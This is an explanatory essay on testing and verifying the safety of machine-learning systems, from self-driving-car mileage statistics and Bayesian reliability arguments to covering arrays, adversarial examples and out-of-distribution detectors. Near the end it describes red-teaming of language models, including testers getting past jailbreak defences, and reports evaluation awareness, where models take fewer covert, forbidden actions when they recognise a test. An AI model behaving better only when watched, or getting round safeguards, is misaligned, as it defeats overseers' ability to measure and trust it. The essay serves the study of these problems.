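If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without a failure is about 50 per cent. Treating every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, for example, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1). A 50 per cent chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century. Showing with 95 per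 cent confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours would take a single copy about 340,000 years without a failure, by the rule of three.

The targets for road vehicles are less strict but also hard to verify by testing. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) puts the acceptable risk of death for a heavy lorry on a motorway at 1 in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, 1,000 lorries would have to drive day and night for 34 years without a death to show that they meet this target.

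*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) traces this problem to debates about civil aviation in the 1990s. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, published the main arguments in 1993. Nobody could show convincingly that complex software had no faults, or test it enough to show that the remaining faults would rarely cause a catastrophe, because a system could be much worse than required and still pass every test that was practical to run.

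Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities accept evidence that the developers followed approved practices, and do not ask for a failure probability for design faults in software. The British nuclear regulator asks for evidence of excellent production and for independent checks, including statistical testing. Statistical testing is more feasible in a nuclear plant because each protection system is one of several layers and usually doesn't have to reach a failure probability of one in a billion by itself.

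### How many miles?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving round the clock at 25 miles an hour.

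Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent takes much longer than putting a limit on it, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before the cars were released, that they were safe.

A stricter safety target also requires more test miles. Showing that a fleet is ten times as safe as human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, and the public might not accept even that level of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and that 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster.

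A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, accepted the 400-year calculation but asked why the fleet had only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but putting that many cars on public roads amounts to deployment, and the evidence would arrive after the public had taken the risk.

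In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data. At Waymo's stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, the total passed 275 million in July.

Kalra and Paddock's test allows no deaths, so reaching that number is not enough to complete it. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. If that crash counts, the fleet needs to reach about 435 million miles with no further deaths. Waymo has also changed its software many times over those miles. The national fatality rate includes rural roads and motorways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that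 the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The record is much more informative about less severe harm, because it is more common. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result depends on how it estimates the human rate from police reports.

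The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently studied about 50 million of the miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's later figures for that city show 84 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction of 68 per cent would still have been a poor guide to San Francisco.

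Together, these figures are good evidence that the cars have injured fewer people in these cities than human drivers would have. Waymo calls its data "retrospective validation" and says it uses a separate safety case to judge whether its system is ready for the road.

### Adding what engineers know beforehand

Aircraft software enters service without 115,000 years of testing because engineers have examined its design and have good reason to think it contains few or no serious faults. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed at City, University of London, combines this prior confidence with test results.

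Ordinary Bayesian inference would require assessors to give a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few people can justify so much detail, and a mathematically convenient choice can produce confidence that the evidence does not support. The conservative method asks only for what assessors can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. In the simplest version, which Bishop and colleagues use, it works as follows:

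1. The assessors state P, the probability that the system has no relevant fault and so will never fail. They do not state how often it would fail if it had one.
2. The system handles T cases without a failure. A fault-free system was certain to do this. A faulty one with failure rate q had a probability of (1 − q)ᵀ, which we can call x.
3. The assessors want the probability that the system will handle k times as many further cases without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, this is

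[P + (1 − P) × xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

4. Nobody knows x, so they use the value that makes the result as low as possible.

Suppose the assessors are 95 per cent confident that the system is fault-free, and want to predict whether it will survive ten times as many cases as they have tested. The worst value of x is about 0.78, which describes a faulty system that had a 78 per cent chance of passing the tests but has only a 9 per cent chance of surviving ten times as many cases. With this value, the formula gives 96 per cent, so n hours without a failure support at least that much confidence in another 10n failure-free hours. If every failure rate had been considered equally likely beforehand, the figure would be only 9 per cent.

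Which faulty system is the worst case depends on how far ahead the assessors are trying to predict. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that different predictions have different worst-case priors, so assessors cannot use one pessimistic prior for all of them.

Most of the 96 per cent was there before the tests. A system with a 95 per cent chance of being fault-free has at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving any number of cases, and testing added about one percentage point. Testing contributes much more when the assessors look only a short way ahead, as the calculations by Bishop and colleagues show:

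| Future cases, compared with past cases | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence in no failures |
|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 93% |
| 5 times as many | 92% |
| The same number | 82% |
| One fifth as many | 50% |
| One twenty-fifth as many | 7% |

Prior confidence can also reduce the 275 million miles required of self-driving cars. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles without a death would be enough if assessors were already 90 per cent confident that the cars were a hundred times as safe as the target. Cars that safe would have fewer than one death in 10 billion miles, and such confidence in a new kind of car would be hard to justify.

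Even modest prior confidence in a learned model is hard to justify, because engineers cannot trace requirements through its parameters as they can through code. Nobody can believe that the camera component never fails, but assessors can say how confident they are that its failure rate is below some small bound. Bishop and colleagues point out that the cautious calculation then treats the bound as the true rate. With a bound of 1 in 1,000, assessors would still have to predict a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 after a billion cases without a failure.

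Lowering the bound requires other evidence. For cars, Bishop and colleagues suggest laboratory tests, simulation and driving on closed tracks. Much of this evidence comes from further testing, on cases that may differ from real use in the same way the original tests did. For example, a million trips in a simulator without fog give no reason to trust the car in fog.

Strong prior confidence is easier to justify for a simple guard. Bishop and colleagues think a program that brakes for fixed obstacles in a mine or factory could plausibly be fault-free, but they don't expect this in city traffic. Engineers also cannot measure a guard's effectiveness once and reuse the figure for every car, because it depends on whether the guard works in the situations where each car goes wrong.

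*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when assessors allow for dependence between tests, a growing number of failure-free tests can eventually reduce their confidence in a reliability claim. A cautious assessor has to consider that a system slightly less reliable than claimed could produce the same unbroken run if its successes tend to follow one another.

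### Bootstrapping

Nobody needs assurance for a whole fleet's lifetime on the day the first few vehicles enter service. Bootstrapping uses each period of safe operation to justify a longer one. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example for a system that must eventually run for a billion hours:

1. The first few copies will run for about 100,000 hours in their first year, so the engineers only need confidence about that period.
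2. With strong prior confidence and the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough. Ten copies could complete them in six weeks.
3. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support confidence in up to a million more, spread over a larger fleet.
4. The engineers repeat this each year as the fleet grows.

Bishop and colleagues apply the method to a test fleet, starting from 80 per cent prior confidence and requiring 90 per cent confidence that there will be no accidents. With these figures, each car-month already driven allows three more. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. Those 13 car-months allow another 39, which nine cars would complete in 4.3 months.

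The faster the number of cars grows, the sooner they use up the amount of future driving that past driving supports. If past driving supports five times as much future driving and the number of cars stays the same, one safe year supports five more. If new cars join at a constant rate from the beginning, one safe year supports only about another year and a half.

Both calculations require future driving to be like past driving. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer trips to predict winter ones, and note that a single test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will operate. Bootstrapping would therefore fail in the fog example just as the 30,000 tests did. A software update can also make past driving unrepresentative, unless engineers can show that the update made the car no less safe. The first of Waymo's school bus incidents followed such an update.

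Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that using early accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk. He made the same criticism of phased deployment and of arguments that a system is "probably perfect". The summary of his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), calls safety testing without a driver unsafe.

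Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it rests on justified prior confidence. But his rejection of "probably perfect" arguments suggests that he is less willing to accept it than they imply. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face a greater estimated risk than later ones, but they consider this ethical because that risk is tolerable from the start and falls as the system keeps operating safely.

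This reply works when engineers understand the system's design well. For a car that depends on learned perception, it assumes the prior confidence that is difficult to justify, and if that confidence is misplaced, pedestrians who never agreed to take part may be the first to find out. Koopman instead proposes bootstrapping on the safety case rather than on test driving. The developers might then expand into a foggy city only once they had evidence that the cars can handle fog, however many safe miles the fleet had driven elsewhere.

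## Tests that search for failures

Developers can test a condition such as fog deliberately instead of waiting for it to appear in a random sample. In the earlier example, 30,000 random tests would probably have included no pedestrians in fog at night, although the component failed on every such image. A tester who suspected fog could have found the fault by testing the component with a dummy on one foggy night. This kind of search is much more likely to find faults that random tests would hardly ever reveal. But because the cases are no longer chosen at random, the share that fail does not estimate how often the component will fail in use.

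### Covering every pair of conditions

One way to search for failures is to test combinations of listed conditions. Suppose the developers list ten conditions that might matter, such as light, weather, clothing and road surface, and give each four values. That makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to stage. A set of tests that covers every pair of values from different conditions, which mathematicians call a covering array, can be far smaller. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover, and each test covers 45 of them. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, report that 24 tests are enough in this case and that at least 21 are necessary.

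A smaller array is easier to check by eye. Four conditions with two values each have 16 combinations, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an array of five tests that covers every pair. For the camera component it could look like this:

| Test | Light | Weather | Clothing | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Pale | Walking |
| 2 | Day | Fog | Dark | In a wheelchair |
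| 3 | Night | Clear | Dark | In a wheelchair |
| 4 | Night | Fog | Pale | In a wheelchair |
| 5 | Night | Fog | Dark | Walking |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, so the tests must include fog at night. But no test has a wheelchair user in dark clothes in fog at night, which is probably the hardest of the sixteen cases. The larger array has the same weakness, because any four of its ten conditions have 256 combinations of values, and 24 tests can include at most 24 of them.

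Some failures occur only when four conditions combine. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page on testing such systems, describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that resulted from a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. NIST says that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors, so testing every five-way to seven-way combination can provide high assurance. With ten conditions that each have four possible values, covering every six-way combination takes at least 4⁶ = 4,096 tests, which is practical in a simulator but hardly practical on a road.

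The limit of six factors is less certain for learned components. It came from studies of ordinary software, where a fault often depends on a few conditions in the code, whereas a network combines thousands of pixel values. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep networks, says its method assumes that most failures involve few factors.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much a covering array can miss. They took 1,500 questions about photographs and altered both the photograph and the wording, using five kinds of change for each, such as blur or typing errors, at four strengths. That gave 20 altered photographs, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations for every question, and they ran all of them on four models. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under all 40 single changes, 26 to 29 per cent were answered wrongly under at least one combination. In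 one case, a model still gave the correct answer, "black", when the photograph was slightly blurred or when the question contained a few misread characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made.

Because Wan and Wang had run every combination, they could work out what a shorter test would have found. A covering array of 25 tests found only 53 to 57 per cent of the affected questions. The same number of tests found 65 to 68 per cent when they started with the strongest changes, and about 80 per cent when they started with the combinations on which other models had failed. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the answers to combined changes were wrong, so an average would have hidden the problem. The models are small by current standards, and another language model graded the answers that did not match a reference exactly. Wan and Wang rechecked the most fragile failures and confirmed 80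 to 89 per cent of them.

Covering arrays did better in a 2023 comparison on automated driving by Klück and colleagues, which NIST quotes. Tests covering every three-way combination found all the listed types of fault, while random tests and a guided search did not always find them all.

### Leaving out a whole domain

Cities differ in ways that nobody would think to include in a list of test conditions. Developers can test many of these differences at once by leaving a whole city out of training. They train the component on four cities, test it on the fifth, and repeat this with each city in turn. The usual held-out test set mixes images from all five cities, so it never tests the component on an unfamiliar city.

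Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran such tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. An ordinary network trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth classified about 79 per cent of sketches and about 97 per cent of photographs correctly. The score for photographs overstates performance on unfamiliar styles, because the network had already been trained on photographs from ImageNet. Developers who start from a model trained on images from the web have the same problem with almost any style or place they hold out for testing.

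The developers also have to keep the left-out city out of their decisions. If they try twenty training methods and keep the one that does best in the fifth city, they have used that city to choose the component. All five cities had dry weather, so success in each of them in turn is no evidence of how the component will perform in snow.

### Checking answers without labels

Running the component on a new image takes almost no effort, but checking the answer requires an annotator. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced for conventional software in 1998, avoids the need for an annotator by comparing a program's answers to two related inputs. The developers take an unlabelled image from the sixth city, mirror it from left to right, and run the component on both versions. Mirroring neither adds nor removes a pedestrian, so the answers should agree. If one is "pedestrian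 ahead" and the other is "clear", one of them must be wrong.

The disagreements also give a lower limit on the error rate. If the two answers differ for 300 of 10,000 images, the component made at least 300 mistakes in 20,000 answers, an error rate of at least 1.5 per cent. The disagreements give no upper limit, because the component may be wrong about both versions of an image. It could miss the man with the sledge whichever way he is walking, and a component that always answers "clear" would pass every mirror test.

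In 2019 Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun reported a test of this kind on the laser-scanning software in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. They added random points to the scans, outside the area where the software looks for obstacles. The extra points should not have made the software detect fewer obstacles inside that area. But it detected fewer in 27 of 1,000 scans with 10 extra points, and in 335 with 1,000 extra points.

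Testers have to be sure that a change is harmless. Heavy blur can erase a distant pedestrian, and then "clear" may be a reasonable answer. Wan and Wang had two annotators read 300 of their altered questions, and they found the meaning intact in all of them. Wan and Wang's tests still need labels, because they compare answers with reference answers. Developers can also use changes that should alter the answer in a known way. If they paste a person into an image of an empty street, a component that always outputs "clear" fails the test.

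### Swapping the background

Testers can also find spurious features by editing inputs. The National Academies recommend "mutation tests", which change the background of an image or randomly alter inputs that should be irrelevant. If testers cut a duck out of a photo of water and paste it onto a lawn, the toy bird classifier changes its answer to "land bird". They can conclude that the classifier was relying on the water without knowing its weights.

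Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built a well-known data set for this problem by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95 per cent of the water birds had water behind them. An ordinary network classified about 97 per cent of images correctly on average, but only about 60 per cent of the water birds shown against land.

In 2020, Kai Xiao and colleagues pasted the object from each image onto other backgrounds, searching for one that would make a network misclassify it. They succeeded for up to 87.5 per cent of images. Pasting can leave unnatural edges, which might confuse a network by themselves, so the researchers also compared objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Both versions contain the same kind of edges, so a difference in accuracy shows reliance on the background.

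Passing such a test is evidence only about the features that testers swapped. In Vandenburgh's Covid-19 example, the model relied on the space above the shoulders in the x-rays. Replacing everything outside the lungs would have revealed this, but the model would have passed a test that removed only the printed markings.

### Searching in a simulator

Nobody can send a child into the road to see whether a car will stop, so developers stage dangerous scenes in simulators. A simulator also lets a program look for the scenes that go wrong. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes one such program, AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues:

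1. The program starts from a recorded drive, including the paths of the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
2. It changes how one or more of the vehicles accelerate and turn.
3. It simulates the laser scans that the car would then have received, and runs the complete driving system on them.
4. It scores the result for collisions, broken traffic laws and passenger discomfort.
5. It repeats this many times and keeps the change with the worst result.

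The search raised the number of collisions by 376 per cent. It succeeds partly because it varies the behaviour of vehicles instead of individual pixels, which leaves far fewer possibilities to try. As Dietterich notes, the resulting collision rate is much higher than in normal driving, so it does not measure the risk of a collision on the road.

Testers can turn search results into a risk estimate if they know how much more often the search produces each case than ordinary use does. Suppose half of 1,000 simulated tests show pedestrians in fog at night, which make up 1 in 100,000 images in use. Each foggy test then counts for only (1/100,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/50,000 of a case. If all 500 foggy tests fail and the others pass, the estimated failure rate is

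(500 × 1/50,000) / 1,000 = 1/100,000

which is the right answer, after 1,000 tests instead of hundreds of thousands. Dietterich reports a related method by Moss and colleagues for a system that detects runways. In their search, 57.2 per cent of the samples fell in regions where the system failed, compared with 0.6 per cent of random samples, and the estimated failure rate was 0.58 per cent. The calculation needs the operational profile, and it leaves out any failure that the search had no chance of producing.

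Failures found in simulation may also not happen in reality. Daniel Fremont and colleagues tested this in 2020 by repeating simulated pedestrian scenes with a real car on a closed track. In a small number of track runs, 62.5 per cent of the scenes that were unsafe in the simulator were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe in the simulator were also safe on the track. False alarms waste engineers' time, but missed failures are worse, because developers who trust the simulator never try those scenes on a track. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes coverage measures for simulated driving tests, therefore records whether each scenario's outcome can be used as evidence, along with the operating conditions, the behaviour and the type of failure.

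### Adversarial examples

An adversarial search starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and looks for a tiny change that makes the network misclassify it. Training uses calculus to compute how each parameter affects the loss, and an attacker can use the same calculus to compute how each pixel affects the score.

Suppose that, for images close to a given one, a model's score for "pedestrian ahead" is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Changing one value by 0.01 moves the score by 0.00001. Changing all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 1.5, which may be enough to change the answer to "clear". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.004. Random testing would therefore almost never find an image like the one an attacker could construct by choosing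 the direction of each change.

Developers can train networks on such images to make them more robust, but progress has been slow. The National Academies reported in 2025 that accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for these defences.

A network may survive an attack only because the attack was weak. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from recently accepted papers and found that seven worked largely by making uninformative the gradients that attackers use to find damaging changes to an input. With better attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Only a formal proof can show that no change within the chosen limit will make the network fail.

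These attacks matter most where somebody wants the system to fail. They can also work in the physical world, for example through stickers on road signs. They are less relevant to ordinary changes in the surroundings. A network that resists every pixel change of 3 per cent may still fail in snow. The National Academies point out that shifts such as a change in the weather often cannot be described as simple alterations to an image.

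### The dispute over neuron coverage

Testers also need a way to decide when they have searched enough. For conventional software they use code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. Aviation uses a stricter version, in which tests must show that every condition in every decision independently affects the outcome. NIST puts the cost of meeting it at 85 to 90 per cent or more of the software development budget. Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because every input passes through the same few lines of multiplication and addition.

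In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test image pushes its output above a chosen threshold. Their program, DeepXplore, searched for images that both activated new neurons and made several similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of wrong answers. Other researchers then devised finer measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one of these, DeepCT, which records which combinations of neurons the tests have activated. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) still listed neuron coverage among the techniques researchers had proposed because complete testing is infeasible for images.

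In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test sets with different levels of neuron coverage and found that the sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects. Their images also looked less natural, and the networks' wrong answers fell into a narrower range of classes. NIST says it is "far from clear" that neuron coverage has a significant relationship with correctness and safety.

The analogy with code fails because a fault in a program is usually in particular lines, while a fault in a network can be in how the neurons' outputs combine. Suppose a bird classifier has two neurons, one that responds to water and one that responds to grass. A photograph of a duck on a pond activates the first and a photograph of a pheasant in a field activates the second, so together they give 100 per cent coverage. The classifier still misclassifies a duck on a lawn, and that photograph activates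 no new neuron.

The errors that DeepXplore found don't show that neuron coverage helped, because the search also rewarded disagreement between networks, which is by itself a good sign of an error. Neuron coverage may still be of some use for generating varied inputs, but there is little evidence that it measures whether developers have tested enough.

### Red-teaming language models

Red-teaming means having people play the attacker. For a language model, the developers first define what counts as a failure, such as giving instructions for a serious crime. Testers then try to cause such a failure by rewording requests, inventing a context or spreading a request over a long conversation. A person or another model judges the replies.

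Language models can also write the attacks. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one to generate 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. Writing that many questions by hand would have taken too long. But the questions reflected what the generating model tended to write, and the count depended on the classifier's criteria for offensiveness.

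Human testers adapt to what they see, so their failure to break a system is more informative. In early 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about dangerous weapons. Nobody found a single method that worked for all ten, but the model refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic reduced these refusals and opened the new version to public attack for about a week. Four people got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single general method.

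The first result came from a serious effort of 3,000 hours and was real evidence about the first version, but it could not be applied to a revised system facing different people. We also cannot use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate from failed attacks, because attacks are not a random sample of ordinary use.

### After the failure is found

Developers usually retrain the component on the failures they find. Suppose a search produces 200 foggy images that the component gets wrong, and after retraining it gets them all right. It may have learned to recognise people in fog, or it may have memorised those images. To find out, the developers need new foggy images, preferably from another night and another street. The old ones remain useful for checking that the fault has not returned in a later version.

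The same caution applies to the AdvSim results. After Wang and colleagues retrained the driving system on the scenes their search had found, collisions fell to 17.7 per cent of cases. That is a large improvement, but Dietterich leaves open how much additional rounds of search and retraining would help. Later searches will probably find fewer failures. That could mean the system has become safer, or that it has adapted to the kinds of scene this program produces. A second search program, built by other people, would help tell the difference. The National Academies similarly recommend that a separate team collect the data for verification.

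These tests cannot find failures caused by conditions that the search does not include. If nobody put sledges on the list of conditions, no covering array will contain one. A simulator without a model of a sledge cannot place one in the road, and small pixel changes to an image of a woman on a zebra crossing will not produce one either. The National Academies say that the validity of learned components depends on the assumption that the training data vary in every important way that new inputs will, and that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

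Newer tools greatly widen the search. Developers can use a language model to suggest thousands of unusual things that might appear on a street, and an image generator to draw most of them. They might well have found the sledge this way. But these tools also learned from recorded data, which has gaps of its own. Dietterich warns in his slides that no single validation method is enough. Using several helps, because a left-out city can contain things that no simulator's designer thought of.

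### When a model can recognise the test

For capable language models, the test setting can itself be a shift from ordinary use. Test conversations often have tidy instructions, invented company names and a convenient opportunity to misbehave, while real ones are messier. When a model distinguishes tests from real use, researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term describes the model's outputs and implies nothing about consciousness.

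In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, while the human comparison group reached 0.92. Ben-David's bound similarly uses a classifier to measure how far apart two sets of inputs are. But a model under test can do the classifying itself, and its behaviour can depend on the result.

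Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. They measured this from the model's written reasoning, so the figures leave out any cases where it recognised a test but didn't write that it had. As noted earlier, such awareness makes covert actions rarer, so tests can understate how often a model would take them when it doesn't think it is being tested.

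Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 0.5 per cent of the tasks that it classifies as tests and in 10 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%

If the model misclassifies 5 per cent of real tasks as tests, its failure rate in use is about 9.5 per cent, four times the 2.4 per cent found in testing. More tests of the same kind would only make the 2.4 per cent figure more precise. This is the "saferous" problem, with "looks like a test" as the hidden condition. Every safe answer in a recognisable test fits both "always safe" and "safe when it looks like a test".

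Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from records of real work, with real files and ordinary errors. This is harder when the forbidden action would do serious damage, because testers must then fake the consequences, and the model may notice signs of the fake. Developers can also suppress internal patterns associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour increased in some of its evaluations, which suggests the ordinary scores were somewhat too favourable. The results do not give the true rate of misaligned behaviour in real use, because the suppression may change other behaviour as well, and Anthropic could suppress only the patterns it had found.

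## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and limiting harm in use

Even after testing, the man with the sledge may not have appeared in any training image, staged scene or simulation. Developers can prepare for such cases with a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks inputs or outputs while the car is driving and can trigger a safer response. One kind of monitor, an out-of-distribution detector, scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It only has to indicate that the camera component's answer may be unreliable, which it can do without recognising the sledge.

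### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors calculate their score from the classifier's own workings. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. The last layer of the network computes a number z for each label, and a formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of a label = exp(z for that label) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

If z is 4 for "pedestrian ahead" and 0 for "clear", the probabilities are 98.2 and 1.8 per cent. The detector raises an alarm if the larger probability is below a threshold, such as 90 per cent.

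Other detectors use an image's features, the list of numbers the network has reduced it to just before the last layer. Developers average the features of the training images for each label, and the detector measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average. This is usually the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in units of normal variation. If a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three units away.

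Developers can also train several copies of the network from different random seeds and measure how much their predictions disagree. If all the copies give "pedestrian ahead" a probability of 50 per cent, the image is probably ambiguous. If half of them give 99 per cent and the rest give 1 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the copies have learned different rules and the training data did not determine which one applies.

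### Why an unfamiliar input can look familiar

Suppose the toy bird classifier receives a photograph of a boat at sea. The boat has no bird shape, so the shape number is 0, and the background number is 3. With a shape weight of 1 and a background weight of 3, the score is 9, compared with 10 for a real water bird on water. The classifier gives "water bird" a probability of 99.99 per cent. It gives "land bird" almost as high a probability for the duck on the lawn. A detector based on confidence would let both photographs through.

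The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because the networks learn only the aspects of an image that the training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in training, the network may have no feature that registers the difference. In that case, no detector that relies on the network's features can detect the difference either.

Li, Lu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), using a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They gave it pictures of dogs and scored them by Mahalanobis distance. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats.

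Confidence scores did badly too. The researchers tested 14 image networks trained on ImageNet and set each threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images passed as well. The scores can also be low for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network rightly gives no single label high confidence. Confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUC of only about 0.6.

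The usual remedies all have drawbacks. Developers can add an "anything else" label and train on examples of it, but Li and colleagues found that this works only for new things that resemble those examples. Their network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about a large collection of outside images improved detection on most of their tests, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by more than 10 per cent. Disagreement between copies of a network becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate, because the copies agree more even on unfamiliar inputs.

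A separate model of which inputs are common doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar values cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, with the same spread. A perfect model of the familiar values rates −2 and 2 as equally rare, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. To distinguish −2 from 2, the detector would also need information about how the unfamiliar values are distributed.

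Larger networks with broader training are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. But even with features from the largest network Li and colleagues tested, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC. Ordinary detectors, which see no unfamiliar examples in advance, did worse.

Despite these results, a network can answer correctly when an unfamiliar input goes undetected. If it classifies cartoons of cats correctly, there is no need to flag them, and developers build networks to ignore many changes of style and position. For safety, it is more useful to know whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and detecting unfamiliar inputs gives only indirect evidence of that.

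### When a detector can be learned

Theory explains why detectors can do well on some benchmarks and fail elsewhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. They also found conditions under which learning is possible, for example when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

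Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a system cannot always learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, even if they never coincide with familiar ones and there is no limit on the number of examples. Any finite set of examples has gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in those gaps, arbitrarily close to familiar ones.

Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can accept inputs that lie within τ of a training example and reject all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri also have positive results for distributions whose densities change smoothly.

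The difficulty for the camera component is choosing a distance measure. Distances between raw pixels don't help, so developers would have to measure distances between the network's features. If the network has no feature for what makes the sledge unusual, an image of the man pulling it may be well within τ of an image of an ordinary pedestrian or an empty street.

Developers also have trouble measuring how good a detector is. The National Academies describe collecting unfamiliar inputs as paradoxical, because anyone who has them will usually want to train on them. Developers can hold some back, vary how many kinds of novelty they use in training, and extrapolate the detector's error rate from the results. But this estimate assumes that known novelties are representative of future ones, which the National Academies say nobody can test before deployment. For example, a detector that catches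 95 per cent of unusual vehicles in a test may catch far fewer sledges in use.

### One correct alarm in 54

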